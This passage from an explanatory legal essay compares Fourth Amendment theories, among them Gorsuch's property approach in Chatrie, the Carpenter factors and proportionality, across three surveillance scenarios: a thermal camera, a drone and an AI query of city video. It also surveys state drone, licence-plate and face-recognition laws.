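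The city cameras show the model's deepest problem, which is that it treats the government like a private party. In many states, a shopping centre may lawfully search its own video for a customer's face, so under the model, a city probably does not conduct a Fourth Amendment search when it does the same with its own street cameras. But no shopping centre watches a whole city or can arrest the people it finds. Re (2016) argues in *The Positive Law Floor* that the government threatens people's security in ways private parties do not, because of its capabilities, incentives and social role. He would treat privacy laws that bind private people as a minimum. The Amendment would presumptively apply if the police broke one of these laws, and it could still apply if they obeyed them all. This seems a clear improvement, but a court would still need another rule for the cameras.

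In *The Fourth Amendment and General Law*, D'Onfro and Epps (2023) worry that under Baude and Stern's model legislators could remove constitutional protection by rewriting the rules for private parties. They would have judges consult the common-law principles that many states share, and treat each state's rules as evidence of those principles. Judges would also consider custom and social practice, so what people ordinarily do with a device would still matter. One of their examples is whether a homeowner may exclude a drone flying 40 feet above the back garden. They accept that judges will have much less to draw on when a technology is new.

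### Data as property

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court majority relied on *Katz*, while Justice Gorsuch started from the text of the Amendment. He asked whether the location records were among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", and whether the government had searched them. He read historical sources as showing that "effects" covered almost any personal property. In its agreement, Google called the records "your" information, let Chatrie edit, export or delete them, and promised to guard them against unauthorised access. Virginia's Computer Crimes Act also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch concluded that Chatrie owned something like an electronic diary and did not give it up by leaving it with Google, just as a driver does not give up a car by handing the keys to a valet. In his view, the government searched the diary when it made Google look through the data, and again when officers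 examined the results.

Gorsuch's approach does not depend on how many people use a service or own a device. It could also protect far more than phone locations, because he would abandon the third-party doctrine, which still denies Fourth Amendment protection to bank records.

The property approach is weak because ownership may depend on a company's terms of service. Google could have called the records its own and removed the delete button. Gorsuch suggested in his *Carpenter* dissent that ordinary law sometimes cannot defeat a Fourth Amendment interest, because the Amendment should still protect the "modern analogues" of specific rights known at the founding. That might keep Google's terms from settling the matter, but only if a court accepted that a location log is such an analogue. D'Onfro and Epps point out that he left open in the same dissent whether current law or the common law of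 1791 decides what belongs to a person. In *Chatrie* he used history to define "effects" and modern contracts and statutes to show ownership, which suggests a mixture of the two. Kerr adds that *Katz* already protects a bag left with a friend or a shop assistant, so part of this approach may change courts' reasoning more than their results.

The thermal camera is an easy case for Gorsuch, who cited *Kyllo* as an example of searching a home from outside. The drone case depends largely on his definition of a search, which is to "look over or through" something to find something. A drone pilot hunting for marijuana does that, but so does an officer peering at a garden from the street, and the Court has long held that such looking is not a search. The physical-intrusion test from *Jones* may not help the householder either. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that this test depends on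 intrusion itself, not trespass law, and it is unclear whether a drone 200 feet up intrudes on a garden.

The woman in the city's video has the weakest claim under a property approach. The city made the recordings and owns them, so they are hardly her papers or effects, even though they may reveal as much as Chatrie's diary did.

### The *Carpenter* factors

The law professor Matthew Tokson has drawn a general test from *Carpenter*. In *The Aftermath of Carpenter*, his 2022 study of how lower courts applied the decision, he identifies six considerations: how revealing the data are, how much police collect, how many people the collection affects, whether people can avoid creating the data, whether a device creates them automatically, and how cheaply police can get them. He found that courts relied especially on how revealing the data were, how much police collected, and whether disclosure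 was automatic.

These factors point strongly towards a search in the city-camera case. A month of video is revealing and extensive, the cameras record everyone, nobody can easily avoid them, and the query costs almost nothing. A single drone photograph has few of these features, though daily flights would have more. The factors fit the thermal-camera case badly, because one scan collects very little data about one household. A court would find a search there mainly because *Kyllo* already protects the inside of a home.

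Under this test, cheap surveillance is more likely to be a search, because cost no longer limits how many people police can watch. Under the availability test, by contrast, a drop in the price of a thermal camera or a face-matching service makes its use less likely to be a search.

Nobody has fixed the weight of each factor, so an officer may not be able to predict the result. *Chatrie* also makes it harder to rely on the amount of data. Kagan refused to treat two hours of location records as too little to count, and wrote that Fourth Amendment protection applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". A test under which more data makes a court more likely to find a search is hard to reconcile with that passage, unless courts use the amount only to decide whether a new kind of record is protected at all.

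### Matching suspicion to intrusion

Slobogin has long argued for a principle of proportionality, under which police need a stronger justification for more intrusive methods. He would give "search" something like its everyday meaning, so most deliberate surveillance would count, and the main question would be how much suspicion the police need. A very intrusive method would require probable cause or more, and a mild one much less. The Supreme Court took a step in this direction in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), when it let officers stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause.

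This rule avoids an awkward feature of current law, which is that police need either a warrant or no reason at all. All three officers would have to justify their surveillance. The thermal scan and the month of video would need strong grounds, while the drone photograph might need only a specific reason to suspect the householder.

Slobogin would use surveys to help measure intrusiveness, and the ratings would not rise or fall with a device's sales. In his study with Schumacher, people rated watching someone through binoculars about as intrusive as searching a garage. But if people grew used to a device and began to rate it as harmless, police would need less justification to use it. Familiarity could then weaken protection, as it can under the availability test, but only if people's attitudes changed.

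Anthony Amsterdam warned in 1974 that a sliding scale would turn the Amendment into "one immense Rorschach blot", in which judges could see whatever they liked. Officers would also need to know where each new method fell on the scale before using it. A court that accepts weak suspicion for mild surveillance may gradually accept it for more serious kinds.

### The same three cases

| Rule | Phone thermal camera aimed at a house | Drone photograph of a garden | AI query across city cameras | Role of public availability |
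|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at the home | Search | Search if the line includes the garden | No search | None |
| Equilibrium-adjustment | Search | Uncertain | Probably a search | Matters only if suspects gain from the tool too |
| Positive law model | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Probably no search | Enters through what private people may lawfully do |
| Gorsuch's property approach | Search | Uncertain | Probably no search | None |
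| *Carpenter* factors | Probably a search, because of *Kyllo* | Probably no search | Search | Low cost favours the person watched |
| Proportionality | Search needing strong grounds | Search needing some grounds | Search needing strong grounds | May affect how intrusive people find a method |

The rules mostly lead to the same result for the thermal camera, where a strict availability test is most likely to favour the police. Their results differ most for the city's cameras. Rules based on places, ownership or private rights tend to produce a finding of no search, because the woman was in public and the city owns the video, while rules based on what police gain or learn lead to a finding that there was a search. A court could use a fixed line for homes and the *Carpenter* factors for records of people's movements, and it wouldn't need sales figures for either.

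### What legislatures have done

Legislators can restrict police surveillance without deciding whether it is a search. In *Regulating Law Enforcement's Use of Drones*, Smith (2015) counted thirteen states that had passed laws limiting police drones.

Florida's drone statute bars police from using drones to gather evidence, with exceptions that include a warrant and imminent danger to life. Florida courts may not admit evidence that police gather in violation of it. The statute also forbids private people to use a drone to record images of someone's property for surveillance without that person's written consent, if doing so violates the person's reasonable expectation of privacy. The statute presumes that people have this expectation on their own land if nobody standing lawfully at ground level could see them, even if a drone could. Florida's legislators thus rejected the reasoning of *Ciraolo*,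 at least for drones.

A Virginia law on license plate readers took effect in July 2025. As enacted, it lets police use the systems only for listed purposes, such as investigating a crime or finding a missing person, and generally requires them to delete the data after 21 days. A 2021 Maine law bars most government use of face recognition. Police may request a search if they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in a picture committed a serious crime, but a match alone does not justify an arrest.

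None of these three laws depends on whether the public has the technology. Maine's law nearly reverses the availability test, since anyone in Portland can pay for a face-search website that a detective there generally may not use on a suspect.

Such laws do not automatically change the Constitution. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for driving with a suspended licence when state law required them to issue a summons instead, and the Supreme Court held that the arrest did not violate the Fourth Amendment. For surveillance statutes, Kahn-Fogel (2018) discusses three approaches that Kerr found in the case law. Under the influence model, judges treat a statute as evidence of which expectations are reasonable. Under displacement, they hold back because legislators have acted, and under independence they ignore the statute.

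Baude and Stern's model would divide these laws differently, because it depends only on rules that bind private people. Florida's ban on private drone surveillance could therefore make a police flight a Fourth Amendment search. The limits that Florida, Virginia and Maine place on their own police would not count, even though legislators wrote them to control police surveillance.
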